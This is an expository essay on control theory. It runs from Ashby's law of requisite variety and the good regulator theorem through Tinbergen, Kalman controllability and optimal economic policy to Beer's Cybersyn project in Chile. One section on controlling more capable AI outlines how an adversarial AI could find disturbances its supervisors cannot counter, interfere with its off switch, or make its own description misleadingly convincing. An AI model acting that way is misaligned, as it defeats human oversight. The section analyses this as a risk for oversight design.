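Ashby argued that people can amplify regulation, much as a crane lets a weak arm lift a heavy load. If a water bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day, that makes 36,500 choices between "warmer" and "cooler" in a year, or 36,500 bits. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choices, the designer gets about 36 bits of regulation for each bit of design. In another of his examples, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity by working the controls, but they may be able to if they become mechanics and look after 2,000 air conditioners.

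This does not break the law, because the air conditioners get their information directly from the rooms instead of through the mechanics. The arrangement depends on the disturbances being repetitive, so that one good choice is useful many times. Ashby ended his book by asking whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

In Ashby's simplest case, someone with an unsteady electricity supply picks a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue of three items. This choice takes 1.58 bits of information and removes a year of fluctuations, which occur hundreds of times a second. But 1.58 bits is enough only if the catalogue is accurate. A buyer who cannot trust the label has to test the device, and testing a complicated device could take far more information than choosing it.

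### Must a good regulator be a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, set out to show that a designer of regulators must begin by modelling the system. Their theorem has influenced cognitive science ever since, largely through its title.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, an event in the system and a response by the regulator jointly determine the outcome. The probabilities of the events are fixed, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that one of them, faced with the same event, sometimes brought about outcome x and sometimes y. Shifting a little probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes more predictable and lower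 the entropy, so the regulator could not have been one of the best. Every response that a best regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of these responses leaves the outcomes unchanged and gives a rule with a single response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because it maps the system's events to the regulator's actions.

That is a weak sense of "model", since the train driver's rule, "stop, whatever happens", maps four events to one action and still counts as a model of the railway. The proof shows that a best regulator never needs to vary its response to the same event. It also assumes that the regulator can respond to the event itself, which leaves out the hard part of most real control, working out the state from partial and late readings.

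Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates what the paper proves. The mathematician John Baez made the same criticism in a 2016 blog post, as did the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2021. The proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby concede that others do equally well without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) rejects the theorem as a guide to neural networks because its premises are unlikely to hold in the real world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness but still fully accepts the title's claim that regulation requires internal models.

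Some repairs keep the conclusion by requiring more of the regulator. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* for linear systems. It states that a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance if it is to remove an error completely, even when the system's parameters change slightly. For example, a steady draught stays constant, and the integral term in a PID controller also holds its value once the error is gone. Wentworth's repair gives the regulator only partial data about the system, which it must store before it learns which of many possible tasks it will face. Its memory must then keep everything in the data that is relevant to the system's state.

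Virgo and colleagues keep "every" but change the meaning of "model". Their thermostat counts as a good regulator if, from some set of starting points, the room stays between 19 and 25 degrees for ever. An observer can then list the room conditions that may accompany each internal state of the thermostat while the room stays in that range, and treat the list as the thermostat's "belief". The beliefs update consistently as readings come in. But the observer supplies part of the model, and it may be trivial. For a device that does the same thing in all conditions, the list could include every possible condition. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead represents the world and the regulator as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange symbols.

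Recent proofs about AI agents come closer to establishing the claim in the title of the 1970 paper. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind showed in 2024 that an agent which performs well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can pursue many long, multi-step goals. Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals, making an action have a certain result at most r times in n attempts or making it have that result more than r times. The value of r at which a competent agent switches from one goal to the other reveals the probability it acts on. If the true probability is one half and the agent always chooses as well as possible, goals about 200 steps long determine its estimate to within 5 percentage points.

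The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the environment's rules stay fixed. Richens and colleagues also found that agents that optimize only for the next step need no such model. This fits the thermostat, which needs very little knowledge because it has one target and a forgiving environment. The need for a model grows with the number of different goals the controller must be able to achieve.

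### "Society has too much variety"

General readers usually meet the law as a slogan. The Cybernetics Society gives the common form, "Variety absorbs Variety", beside Ashby's own wording, that only variety in the regulator can force down variety due to the disturbance. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, written for people who run organisations, states the law as requiring at least as many distinct responses as there are states the situation can present, which is again the strong version without the condition. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of Ashby, criticises many references to the law for distorting it or having only the most tenuous connection to what he wrote.

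The number of states a society has depends on what one counts. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, imagines a nation of a million citizens, each either rich or poor and either communist or capitalist. Each citizen has four possible states, so the nation has 4^1,000,000, or two million bits of variety. If the government cares only about how many rich communists there are, the variety is about 20 bits. If it cares only whether there are any, one bit is enough. The claim that society has too much variety therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker names the quantities that matter.

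The variety a regulator needs depends just as much on the intended outcome and the tolerance allowed. For example, a welfare office might serve households in 1,000 different circumstances. If the aim is for every household to receive exactly what it needs, and each circumstance calls for a different amount, the office needs 1,000 responses and the information to choose among them. If the aim is for nobody's income to fall below a set level, the office needs only one response, which is to pay everyone that amount. People who disagree about whether the state can "handle the complexity" of poverty may actually disagree about which aim it should pursue. The claim also needs a list of the responses the office actually has and a period, since a disturbance that comes once a decade makes different demands from one that comes daily.

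Ashby was not always this careful. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, so far as regulation went, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and praised the statement as exact. It is exact only if the dictator responds to each disturbance personally and each of his orders has a different result in every circumstance. A curfew does not meet these conditions, nor does a dictator who appoints officials to regulate on his behalf, which is the amplification Ashby describes a few chapters later.

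Some critics doubt that the law has much to offer institutions. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and argues that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to overlook effective controllers. Berrisford questions how well Ashby's game fits the world. The game has a single regulator, whereas a firm or a nation has several controllers acting on the same quantities, and the people in it have aims of their own. Enough variety is therefore at best a necessary condition for control. Dewhurst is right that the law is a tautology in the sense that any theorem is one, but it can still be used to find mistakes, much as arithmetic can show that a budget doesn't add up. Using it this way first requires a table of the outcomes that each disturbance and response would produce, and for a society, filling in that table is nearly all of the work.

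### Does it mean that people cannot control a more capable AI?

Some writers on AI safety conclude from Ashby's law that people must either learn to think much faster or give up control, because AI systems will produce more kinds of situation, and faster, while people's capacity to respond stays roughly the same. The arithmetic supports them for an arrangement in which each AI agent raises one question a second and each question needs the right choice among 1,000 answers. Answering one agent then takes about 10 bits per second, which is all that one person can manage on Zheng and Meister's estimate. A hundred agents would need a hundred people working without pause.

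The argument fails as a general proof because people only have to match the variety of disturbances that still reach the things they care about after buffering, and the AI's capability does not fix that variety. A chess program considers millions of positions that its owner could never follow, but the owner can still switch it off. Switching off works like the driver's "stop". It fails when stopping is itself harmful, as in the tunnel, and this might be true of an AI that runs a power grid. It also fails if the AI can interfere with the switch.

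An AI that works against its supervisors also differs from the disturbances Ashby considers, which come from weather, traffic and chance. It can search for a disturbance to which R has no good response, and finding one is enough to defeat R. Counting R's responses will not show whether such a gap exists, because that depends on which disturbances the responses can counter.

In principle, the supervisors could use amplification by choosing one trustworthy AI system and letting it regulate the rest, as the mechanics do with their air conditioners. The choice might take very few bits. But like the buyer with the catalogue, the supervisors would have to rely on a description of what they were choosing, and a system more capable than they are may also be better at making its own description convincing.

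## 1960 to 1981: Kalman's controllability and the theory of economic policy

Ashby counted the responses that a regulator can choose among, but a finance minister would more naturally count *instruments*, the separate things a government can set, such as a tax rate, a budget or an exchange rate. In 1952 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who had run the Netherlands' Central Planning Bureau since 1945, published a rule for how many instruments a government needs. Under this rule, which Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) call his "golden rule" in *The theory of economic policy*, a policymaker can reach fixed targets if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets.

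The rule follows from school algebra. Suppose that each unit of public spending raises production by 1 and worsens the trade balance by 0.5, while each unit of devaluation improves both by 1. The government wants to raise production by 3 and keep the trade balance unchanged. This gives two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is 2 units of spending and 1 of devaluation. Suppose instead that the second instrument is a tax cut, which has the same effects per unit as spending. The government still has two instruments, but both worsen the trade balance by 0.5 for every unit of extra production. It therefore cannot meet both targets, which is why the instruments have to be independent.

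A government with too few instruments to hit all its targets can still get as close as possible. Instead of fixing targets that must be hit exactly, Henri Theil, another Dutch economist, had the government minimize a loss that grows with the square of each miss. If the government in the example can use only spending, and both misses count equally, it should spend 2.4 units. Production then rises by 2.4 instead of 3, and the trade balance worsens by 1.2.

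### Phillips adds time

Tinbergen's equations leave out time, so they give the settings that would eventually produce the desired result but not the path there. Engineers were better placed to work out that path, and two of them tried. According to Neck's *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy*, Arnold Tustin, who had measured the wartime gunners, was the first to treat economic policy as a control problem. His 1953 book drew economic models as block diagrams, like electrical circuits.

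Bill Phillips, a New Zealander, trained as an engineer before turning to economics. In 1949, at the London School of Economics, he built a machine in which coloured water ran through transparent tanks and pipes to represent income, saving, taxes and spending. The economist James Meade taught with it, putting one student in charge of fiscal policy and another of monetary policy to show what happens when the two students don't coordinate.

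In 1954 Phillips applied the three parts of a PID controller to government spending. A small model illustrates the problem he faced. The *output gap* is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, in per cent. In the model, the gap keeps 0.8 of its value from one period to the next, and weak demand lowers it by 1 point in every period from now on. With no policy, the gap sinks towards −5. A proportional policy with a gain of 0.5 stops the fall at about −1.4. An integral policy with the same gain eventually eliminates the slump, but the gap first swings from −1.3 in period 2 to +0.8 in period 6, and the swings, each about eight periods long, die away slowly. Phillips added the derivative part to damp them.

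According to Neck, one of the most important results of this work was the discovery that "intuitive" stabilisation policies can destabilise even simple models. But Phillips found his policies by trying them out, which is hard to do in a model with many variables. Such a model also raises the question of whether any policy would work at all, which hardly comes up with one target and one instrument.

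### Kalman's test

The Hungarian-born American engineer Rudolf Kalman answered that question for linear systems in 1960. A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Kalman's test follows from writing out what the inputs do. If the linear model from the first section starts at zero and has n state variables, then after n steps

x(n) = B u(n−1) + A B u(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹ B u(0)

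The latest input has had only one step to act, so it enters through B. The input before it has also passed once through the system's own dynamics, so it enters through AB, and so on back to the start. Every state that the controller can reach is therefore a mixture of the columns of

Q = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The mixtures cover all possible states exactly when Q has *rank* n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. Waiting longer adds no new directions, because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are combinations of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). The starting point doesn't matter either, because the controller can work out where the system would drift by itself and use the inputs to make up the difference between that state and the target.

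### One instrument, two targets

The smallest interesting economy has two state variables, the output gap and inflation, with inflation measured from some starting level. The gap keeps 0.8 of its value each period and responds one for one to policy. Inflation keeps all of its value and rises by 0.3 times the gap. In the order gap, inflation:

A = [[0.8, 0], [0.3, 1]], B = (1, 0)

Policy has no direct effect on inflation, and there is one instrument for two targets, so by Tinbergen's rule policymakers could not choose values for both. Kalman's test shows that the single instrument can bring the economy to any pair of values. The columns of Q are B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.8, 0.3), and since neither is a multiple of the other, they are independent and Q has rank 2.

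Suppose the gap and inflation both start at zero, and the government wants a gap of 1 and inflation of 2 after two periods. Only the first input can affect inflation by then, so 0.3 times that input must equal 2, and the input must be about 6.67. The second input must then be −4.33 to bring the gap down from 0.8 × 6.67 = 5.33 to 1. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the government then tries to keep the gap at 1.

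| Period | Output gap | Inflation | Policy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 0 | −4.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The economy reaches the target in period 2 and leaves it at once. Inflation rises whenever the gap is positive, so no policy can keep the gap at 1 and inflation at 2. This government can hold the economy steady only at a gap of zero, with inflation at whatever level it has reached.

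The route is also unreasonable, because it requires a boom of nearly 7% of production, followed by an input almost as large in the other direction. Inflation in this economy depends only on the sum of past gaps, so 2 points of inflation always take 6.67 points of gap in total. A government could spread that total over nearly seven periods at about 1 point each. The rank test does not distinguish between the two routes, because it places no limit on the inputs.

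### Reaching a target and holding it

Buiter and Gersovitz (1981), in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, pointed out that the conditions for dynamic controllability are weaker than Tinbergen's. In the two-variable economy, Kalman's test establishes that policy can bring the economy to a point, but keeping it there depends on Tinbergen's count. The same distinction holds for any controllable linear model. With k independent instruments, the steady states that a policy can maintain form a k-dimensional set, which is a line when there is one instrument. A government therefore needs at least three instruments to choose the lasting values of three targets freely, as Tinbergen said.

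Buiter and Gersovitz also argued that reaching a state can be of economic interest even if nobody can maintain it. A country that must meet limits on inflation and borrowing in the year it applies to join a currency union is an example, because it needs to meet them only in that year.

Economists had taken some time to ask the dynamic question. Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, blamed the habit of working with one target and one instrument. Such models always pass Kalman's test, however complicated their lags, so the question never came up. Preston was also answering Culbertson, who had written that Tinbergen's framework had no clear application to dynamics. Preston showed that if a government has as many independent instruments as there are state variables, B alone has full rank,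 and the economy is controllable whatever A contains. Tinbergen's rule is therefore still a sufficient condition for controllability. With fewer instruments, controllability also depends on A, that is, on whether the economy's own connections carry the effects of policy to the variables it doesn't affect directly. Preston published the result in 1974, and the economist Masanao Aoki published a dynamic version of Tinbergen's condition in 1975.

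When the test fails, policy cannot affect some part of the economy, either directly or indirectly. If the 0.3 in the example were 0, inflation would stay where it was no matter what the government did to the gap. Preston suggested that this might partly explain why real economies are hard to control, in addition to the usual explanations of poor data, poor models and lack of expertise.

When an economy fails Kalman's condition, the consequences depend on how the part that policy can't affect behaves on its own. If that part is unstable, no policy can stabilise it. If it settles, policy can't make it settle faster, which is usually what the government wanted. The New Keynesian model, which many central banks use, has a part that policy can't affect. *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* (2020) applies Kalman's condition to a version in which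 the output gap is the instrument and the state consists of inflation and a shock to firms' costs. This version fails the condition because the output gap doesn't affect the cost shock. The central bank can still stabilise inflation as long as the shock fades with time.

### Optimal control and the "supertool" of 1973

Controllability guarantees that some path to the desired state exists, but that path may be undesirable. To choose among paths, economists in the 1970s borrowed *optimal control*, which minimises a total loss over time, as Theil had done for a single moment. The loss is usually the sum of the squared deviations of the target variables from their desired values and the squares of the policy inputs, so drastic policies increase the loss.

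Suppose the two-variable economy has inflation 2 points too high and a gap of zero. Bringing inflation to its target in two periods would take a recession of 6.67%. If the squared gap, squared inflation and squared input all count equally, and the horizon is long, the best policy is a fixed feedback rule:

u = −0.71 × gap − 0.57 × inflation

Under this rule the gap never falls below about −1.2, and inflation is down to just under 1 after four periods. This policy is far more sensible and requires no trial and error. If the weights change, a computer can find the new rule in a moment.

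The method spread quickly. According to Neck, Robert Pindyck led the way with a small quarterly model of the post-Korean War American economy, and in September 1972 the staff of the Federal Reserve Board began using optimal control to prepare recommendations on the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In May 1973 *Business Week* described control theory as potentially "a mathematical supertool" for economic management. In Britain, where governments often adjusted taxes and spending, critics of this "fine-tuning" believed the economy would return to equilibrium without help. Budd replied in *The Debate on Fine-Tuning* that adjustments could still be desirable, because in principle they could speed up the return. In the two-variable economy, for instance, a gap takes about three periods to halve by itself, but one well-judged input closes it immediately.

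Economists got something more modest than the supertool. The method computed policies for them and gave them a more systematic way to learn how their models behaved than running one simulation after another. In 1985 the economist David Currie asked in a title whether policy design and control theory were "a failed partnership". The best-known reason for doubt was Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so the numbers in A and B change too.

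Neck adds objections that would apply even if people never reacted. A squared loss penalizes unemployment below the target as much as unemployment above it, though it isn't clear that a country can overshoot full employment. The mathematics also assumes a single planner who stands outside the economy. With several planners, the outcome can be worse than the compromise that the two controllers of the shared room reached. Acocella and colleagues show that if two authorities each have enough instruments to satisfy Tinbergen's rule but want different values for the same target, their contest has no equilibrium. Neck concludes that control models are useful for checking consistency, by working out what a given set of goals would require of the instruments, but that game theory is a better basis for a theory of policy.

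### Brainard and the strength of the medicine

So far the government has known exactly what its instrument does. William Brainard, an economist at Yale, dropped that assumption in 1967. Suppose the government wants to raise the gap by y, and each unit of input raises it by 1 on average, but the true effect varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. The expected squared miss from an input of u is then

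(u − y)² + s²u²

The first term is the miss that the government plans. The second comes from the uncertain effect, and it grows with the size of the input because a strong policy multiplies any error about its strength. The sum is smallest at

u = y / (1 + s²)

A government that is unsure how strongly its instrument works should therefore aim to close only part of the gap. If y is 2 and s is 0.5, it should use 1.6 and expect to fall short by 0.4. Uncertainty about outside disturbances has no such effect. If the model is linear, the loss is quadratic and the effects of policy are known, the best policy is the same as if the disturbance were certain to equal its average, as Herbert Simon and Theil had already shown in the 1950s.

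Brainard's result also breaks the counting rule. By Tinbergen's count, a government with one target needs one instrument, and a second is superfluous. Suppose there is a second instrument with the same average effect and the same uncertainty, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. These are the results for a desired rise of 2:

| Policy | Input | Expected rise | Expected squared miss |
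|---|---|---|---|
| One instrument, full strength | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| One instrument, Brainard's strength | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Two instruments together | 0.89 each | 1.78 | 0.44 |

Using both instruments nearly halves the expected miss, for the same reason that holding several shares reduces an investor's risk. Because their effects are uncertain, two instruments will generally miss two targets, even though there is one instrument for each target. Claims that a policy can hit a target exactly should therefore be checked against the model's assumptions. For example, *Fiscal policy design in Greece in the aftermath of the crisis* (2018) derives rules for government spending that meet GDP targets exactly, but its model has no random element.

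Brainard's advice has exceptions. If the government doesn't know how persistent inflation is, a stronger response can be better, because the danger is letting inflation take hold. A government may also want to move an instrument further than the formula recommends to learn how well it works, since the effect of a small change is hard to tell from noise.

### Was American inflation controllable in the 1970s?

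The usual explanation for rising inflation in the United States in the 1970s is that the Federal Reserve, under Arthur Burns and then William Miller, did not raise interest rates enough. Johansen and Juselius (2024), in *Inflation control in a CVAR model*, checked whether higher rates could have controlled inflation. They used monthly data from January 1970 to May 1979 on the federal funds rate (the Fed's instrument), the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills and consumer price inflation. Their model, a cointegrated vector autoregression, describes quantities that wander over time but stay in a long-run relation to each other.

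Such models have a counterpart to Kalman's test. A central bank can stabilise a wandering inflation rate around a target only if a shock to its instrument has a nonzero long-run effect on inflation. Johansen and Juselius estimated this effect at 2.72, with a t-value of 4.79, far larger than chance would readily produce. The condition therefore holds, and a rule applied every month would in theory have kept inflation around, say, 2%.

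But a rise in the funds rate went with higher inflation in the long run, so the stabilising rule would have required the Fed to cut rates when inflation was too high. Johansen and Juselius concede that it would be hard to persuade a central banker of this. They suggest that higher rates raised firms' costs. They found much the same effect after adding unemployment, long-term interest rates, money and growth to the model. In the published version of *Inflation Control in a CVAR Model*, they conclude that raising the funds rate could not have brought inflation down in this period.

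A more ordinary explanation is that the Fed raised rates whenever it saw inflation coming, so the two would have risen together even if the higher rates were holding inflation back. Later events also count against the published conclusion, at least as a general guide. From October 1979 the Fed under Paul Volcker pushed the funds rate to nearly 20%, and inflation fell from about 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, with a severe recession in between. Either the relationships changed after 1979 or the estimate was wrong about the years before.

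### What a rank test on an estimated model can show

A failed test can be very useful because, if the model is right, no amount of skill with the existing instruments will help and the government needs a new one. But a model fails only if certain numbers in it are exactly zero or exactly in proportion, and statistical estimates almost never come out that way. The zeros usually come from the economist's prior assumption that one thing does not affect another, so a failure mostly reflects that assumption.

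Passing the rank test, by contrast, is nearly automatic. Suppose a central bank sets one interest rate for two regions that respond to it equally, and wants a gap of 1 in the north and 0 in the south within two periods. If gaps in the north keep 0.8 of their value each period and gaps in the south keep 0.6, the bank can reach this target with an input of 5 in the first period and −3 in the second. If the south keeps 0.79, the model still passes with a rank of 2, but the inputs become 100 and −79. Estimates could easily be off by more than the 0.01 difference between the regions, so the bank might not know which region will recover faster.

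Estimation errors matter in the two-variable economy too. If the 0.3 that links inflation to the gap has a standard error of 0.15, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from almost 0 to 0.6. The first input needed for 2 points of inflation could then be as small as 3.3 or larger than any government could supply. A test of whether the link differs significantly from zero, like the one Johansen and Juselius used, is more informative than a rank, but it doesn't show how large an input is needed. Chevillon and Kurita, who applied the same approach to carbon abatement in *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?* (2023), say explicitly that they test whether a policy can be effective, not how to carry it out.

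Preston raised the problem of limits on policy instruments in 1972. In theory, a controllable economy in continuous time can move between any two states as fast as anyone likes. Faster moves require larger changes in the instruments, so in practice there is a shortest time in which a government can make the move, and limits on the instruments shrink the set of states it can reach. Preston thought this relevant to interest rates, which seems plausible now that several central banks have spent years with rates close to zero and little room to cut them.

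Finally, the data may come from an economy that somebody was already controlling. A perfect thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by running the heater more on cold days and less on warm ones. Comparing the records of heating and temperature would suggest that the heater has no effect. Chevillon and Kurita (2025), in *Towards empirical assessments of controlled cointegrated models*, studied a related problem by simulating an economy with three variables 10,000 times. A standard procedure found the correct number of long-run relationships about 95% of the time on data from before the policy began, but only about half the time on data from the controlled economy. They propose a different statistical model that can recover the policy from such data. Without a correction of this kind, a period of erratic policy may be a better guide to what the instruments do than a period of successful policy.

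## 1963 to 1973: government as a nervous system, and Chile's Project Cybersyn

The economists who borrowed control theory mostly treated a government as one decision-maker with a list of instruments. Karl Deutsch, a Prague-born political scientist who taught in the United States, studied how messages travel inside a government. His 1963 book *The Nerves of Government* proposed studying government less as a matter of power and more as one of steering. The word "government" itself goes back to the same Greek word for steering as "cybernetics".

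Deutsch judged a government's steering by four quantities. *Load* is how much, and how fast, the situation moves away from the government's goal. *Lag* is how long the government takes to respond, and *gain* is how strongly it responds to a given error. *Lead* is how far ahead of the latest news the government aims.

Suppose the number of schoolchildren grows by 10,000 a year, and a government needs three years to build classrooms after counting pupils. If it builds to match the latest count, it will always be 30,000 places short. The growth is the load and the three years are the lag. The government can shorten the lag or build for the number of pupils it expects in three years, which is called lead. Gain is the number of places it orders for each one it finds missing, and it has to be lower when the lag is longer.

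These measures apply to democracies and dictatorships alike, which was much of their appeal. They are hard to use because a parliament pursues many goals at once and has a different lag for each. They also don't measure what Deutsch called the "creative intelligence function", which Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, describes as the ability to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies when conditions change.

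### Beer's viable system

Deutsch offered a way to assess governments, but no design for one. Stafford Beer did have a design. He was a British management consultant who had started out around 1950 by using statistical charts to control production in steelworks. Beer's *Brain of the Firm* (1972, with a second edition in 1981) took the human nervous system as the pattern for any organisation that can survive in a changing environment. This *viable system model* has five functions, which Beer simply numbered:

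| System | What it does | In a bus company |
|---|---|---|
| One | Does the work | The depots |
| Two | Keeps the working units from disrupting each other | The shared timetable |
| Three | Runs the whole from day to day and allots resources | The manager who assigns buses and drivers |
| Four | Looks outward and ahead | The planners who study new housing estates |
| Five | Settles policy, balancing Three against Four | The board |

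Each depot is also a viable system and needs the same five functions on a smaller scale. Beer applied this nesting to a whole country, with workers inside plants, plants inside enterprises, enterprises inside industrial sectors, and so on up to the nation.

The top level of such a nested system cannot match the variety of the bottom, so by Ashby's law it cannot regulate everything below it. Beer proposed filtering variety on the way up, amplifying it on the way down, and leaving the rest to the people on the spot.

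To filter the data from each plant, Beer first reduced its output to ratios. Suppose a cement works makes 400 tonnes a day, could make 500 with its present equipment, and could make 800 if somebody invested in removing its bottlenecks. Its productivity is 400/500, or 0.8, its latency is 500/800, or 0.625, and their product, 0.5, is its overall performance. A manager can compare these ratios across a cement works and a textile mill, which is impossible with tonnes and metres. A computer then checks each day's ratios and reports only those that have changed by more than chance would explain.

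The report goes to the plant itself, which has an agreed time to fix the problem. If it fails, the system automatically sends an *algedonic* signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) to the next level up, where the same rule applies. Beer made the signal automatic because a manager who is overconfident, lazy or corrupt might not ask for help. In principle an alarm could go from a single plant all the way up to the minister, though Beer thought it would be a disgrace if one ever did.

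Some invented numbers show how strong this filter is. If 400 plants each send ten ratios a day, and one ratio in a hundred looks abnormal, the plants receive 40 alerts a day in total. If every level solves nine problems in ten, four a day reach the enterprises, about three a week reach the sectors, one every 25 days reaches the branch of industry above them, and about one every eight months reaches the minister. These figures hold only if the problems are unrelated. A national fuel shortage would set off alerts in every plant at once, and nearly all of them would reach the minister because no plant could solve the shortage alone.

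In the other direction, a minister's decision contains very little variety. Officials and drivers have to turn an instruction like "Hospitals get fuel first" into thousands of specific deliveries. Traditionally the bureaucracy does this amplifying, but Beer wanted the working units to do more of it themselves, within limits set from above.

### Building Cybersyn

Beer had a chance to try this on a country almost as soon as he had finished the book. In 1970 Chile elected Salvador Allende, its first Socialist president, with a little over a third of the vote. By the end of 1971, according to *Project Cybersyn*, an article the historian Eden Medina adapted from her book, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, Corfo, wrote to ask Beer for help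 managing the state-run companies. Beer arrived in November and had a plan ready in eight days.

Beer then explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a doctor, by sketching it on paper. Beer had intended System Five, at the top, to be the president, but when he drew this last box, Allende leaned back and said "at last, *el pueblo*", the people.

One of the plan's four parts was Cybernet, a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and radio links. Chile could not afford to import computers, but the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage. Plants would send their figures every day to Santiago, where the project could use one mainframe computer.

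The alarm software, Cyberstride, compared each new figure with the earlier ones and estimated how likely it was to be a random blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. When the figures became harder to interpret, the software automatically became more sensitive. Consultants in London wrote a temporary version by March 1972, while Chilean programmers worked on a permanent one. Tuning was slow at first, and in May it took a week to tune the software for eight series of figures.

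Checo, the economic simulator, projected national income, inflation and foreign exchange years ahead. Its team did not trust the results, mainly because the official statistics the simulator used were old, and some were older than others. Beer wanted to feed it fresh factory data and rerun a ten-year projection every day, but he never managed to.

The last and best-remembered part was the operations room, a hexagon ten metres across with screens on its walls. Anyone sitting there could call up charts by pressing large knobs in the arm of the chair, and five knobs were enough to choose from a list of 30. Beer wanted workers' committees to use such rooms, so the design required no typing. The room was less automatic than it looked, because the team could not afford computer links to the alarm screens and staff changed them by hand. It was in working order on 10 January 1973, though Beer wrote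 that "of course it was not 'running the Chilean economy'".

### How many firms, and how fresh the data

Beer says that the system included about 60% of the enterprises in the nationalised economy by October 1972, and some 70%, or about 400 enterprises, a little later. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) puts the share at 26.7%. The difference may be partly due to what counts as being in the system. Beer concedes that many firms' figures had not yet been calibrated for the software. In July 1972 the software was routinely processing 30 ratios, enough for about three plants by Beer's estimate that each plant needed ten or a dozen.

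The system's main appeal was up-to-date data. Beer estimated that governments in the most advanced countries saw the full economic picture nine months late on average. With that delay, the limit for human operators gives a shortest crossover cycle of three years, even if ministers decide and act instantly. Daily figures would remove most of the delay, at least for problems that somebody can fix within days, such as a shortage of spare parts.

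In practice the warnings could be slower. *Beer's ideas*, a critical essay, quotes the story of a cement-factory manager who noticed that coal was running short and went to the mine to deal with it. Several days later, a warning from Cybersyn about the shortage reached him. This is one anecdote, but it points to a weakness, because people have little reason to keep sending data to a network that reports what they already know. If, as Friedrich Hayek argued, economic knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot, such cases are to be expected.

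### The strikes

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners stopped work, hoping to paralyse the economy and bring Allende down. Shopkeepers joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre beside the telex room, with separate desks for transport, food and other needs. He also set up similar centres in the regions. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, reporting which trucks were available, where supplies were and which roads were open.

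The crisis produced a flood of related alarms, which Beer's filter handles badly. Two of his colleagues had to improvise a way to separate messages that needed an instant decision from those that only gave background. The operations room was still unfinished, and the network had been designed for factories, not distribution. The telex network and the people who read its messages were the parts of Cybersyn that mattered in the crisis.

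Beer reports that a senior minister said the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without these tools. Medina also concludes that the network helped the government survive. How much it helped is harder to say, because neighbourhood committees also organised their own food supplies, the army stepped in, and the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into a new cabinet in November.

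The truck owners struck again in August 1973. Raúl Espejo, who managed Cybersyn in Chile, recorded that between 10% and 30% of the usual lorries were running, but that supplies of fuel and essential food stayed at their pre-strike level. Beer attributed this to the slack that transport normally has, such as parked lorries and idle railway wagons, which quick messages can put to use. But messages could not stop opponents from attacking trucks, buses and trains, and 20 people had died by the middle of August.

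On 8 September Allende ordered the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. The move never took place, and Medina (2011) concludes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the system as a whole "was never completely implemented".

### A tool for workers or for technocrats?

The public quarrel began on 7 January 1973, when the British newspaper *The Observer* ran a story headed "Chile run by computer". Chile's opposition called Cybersyn a new form of surveillance. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, wrote to *New Scientist* that such a system was impossible and that Chile was lucky it was. Others called it technocratic. The charges of surveillance and impossibility conflict, since a system that can't work poses little threat to anyone's freedom.

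Beer replied that he was devolving power. Apart from alarms, each level received only its own figures, and a factory could add its own measure without telling anyone what it measured. The management scholar Rod Thomas has since defended the viable system model against critics who, he argues, use the idea of freedom imprecisely. He also finds that Chile's leaders were not hostile to political freedom or democracy.

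The leaders' intentions may matter less than how easily somebody else could have used the same equipment. The best evidence is Beer's own account. He was troubled that some engineers condescended to the workers at the plants, when they were supposed to be building the models with them. In July 1973 he received messages from the political opposition, which praised the project and wanted to keep it without the worker participation. Beer found these messages obnoxious, but they suggest that worker control depended on who held power, and that the telex network and software did not secure it.

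By April 1973 Beer had written his own assessment of the project, which was harsher than many of his admirers'. He judged that it had met its technical aims and that managers might yet use the tools. But he found it unclear whether the project had helped the people, and he thought it was failing as an attempt at a new system of government.

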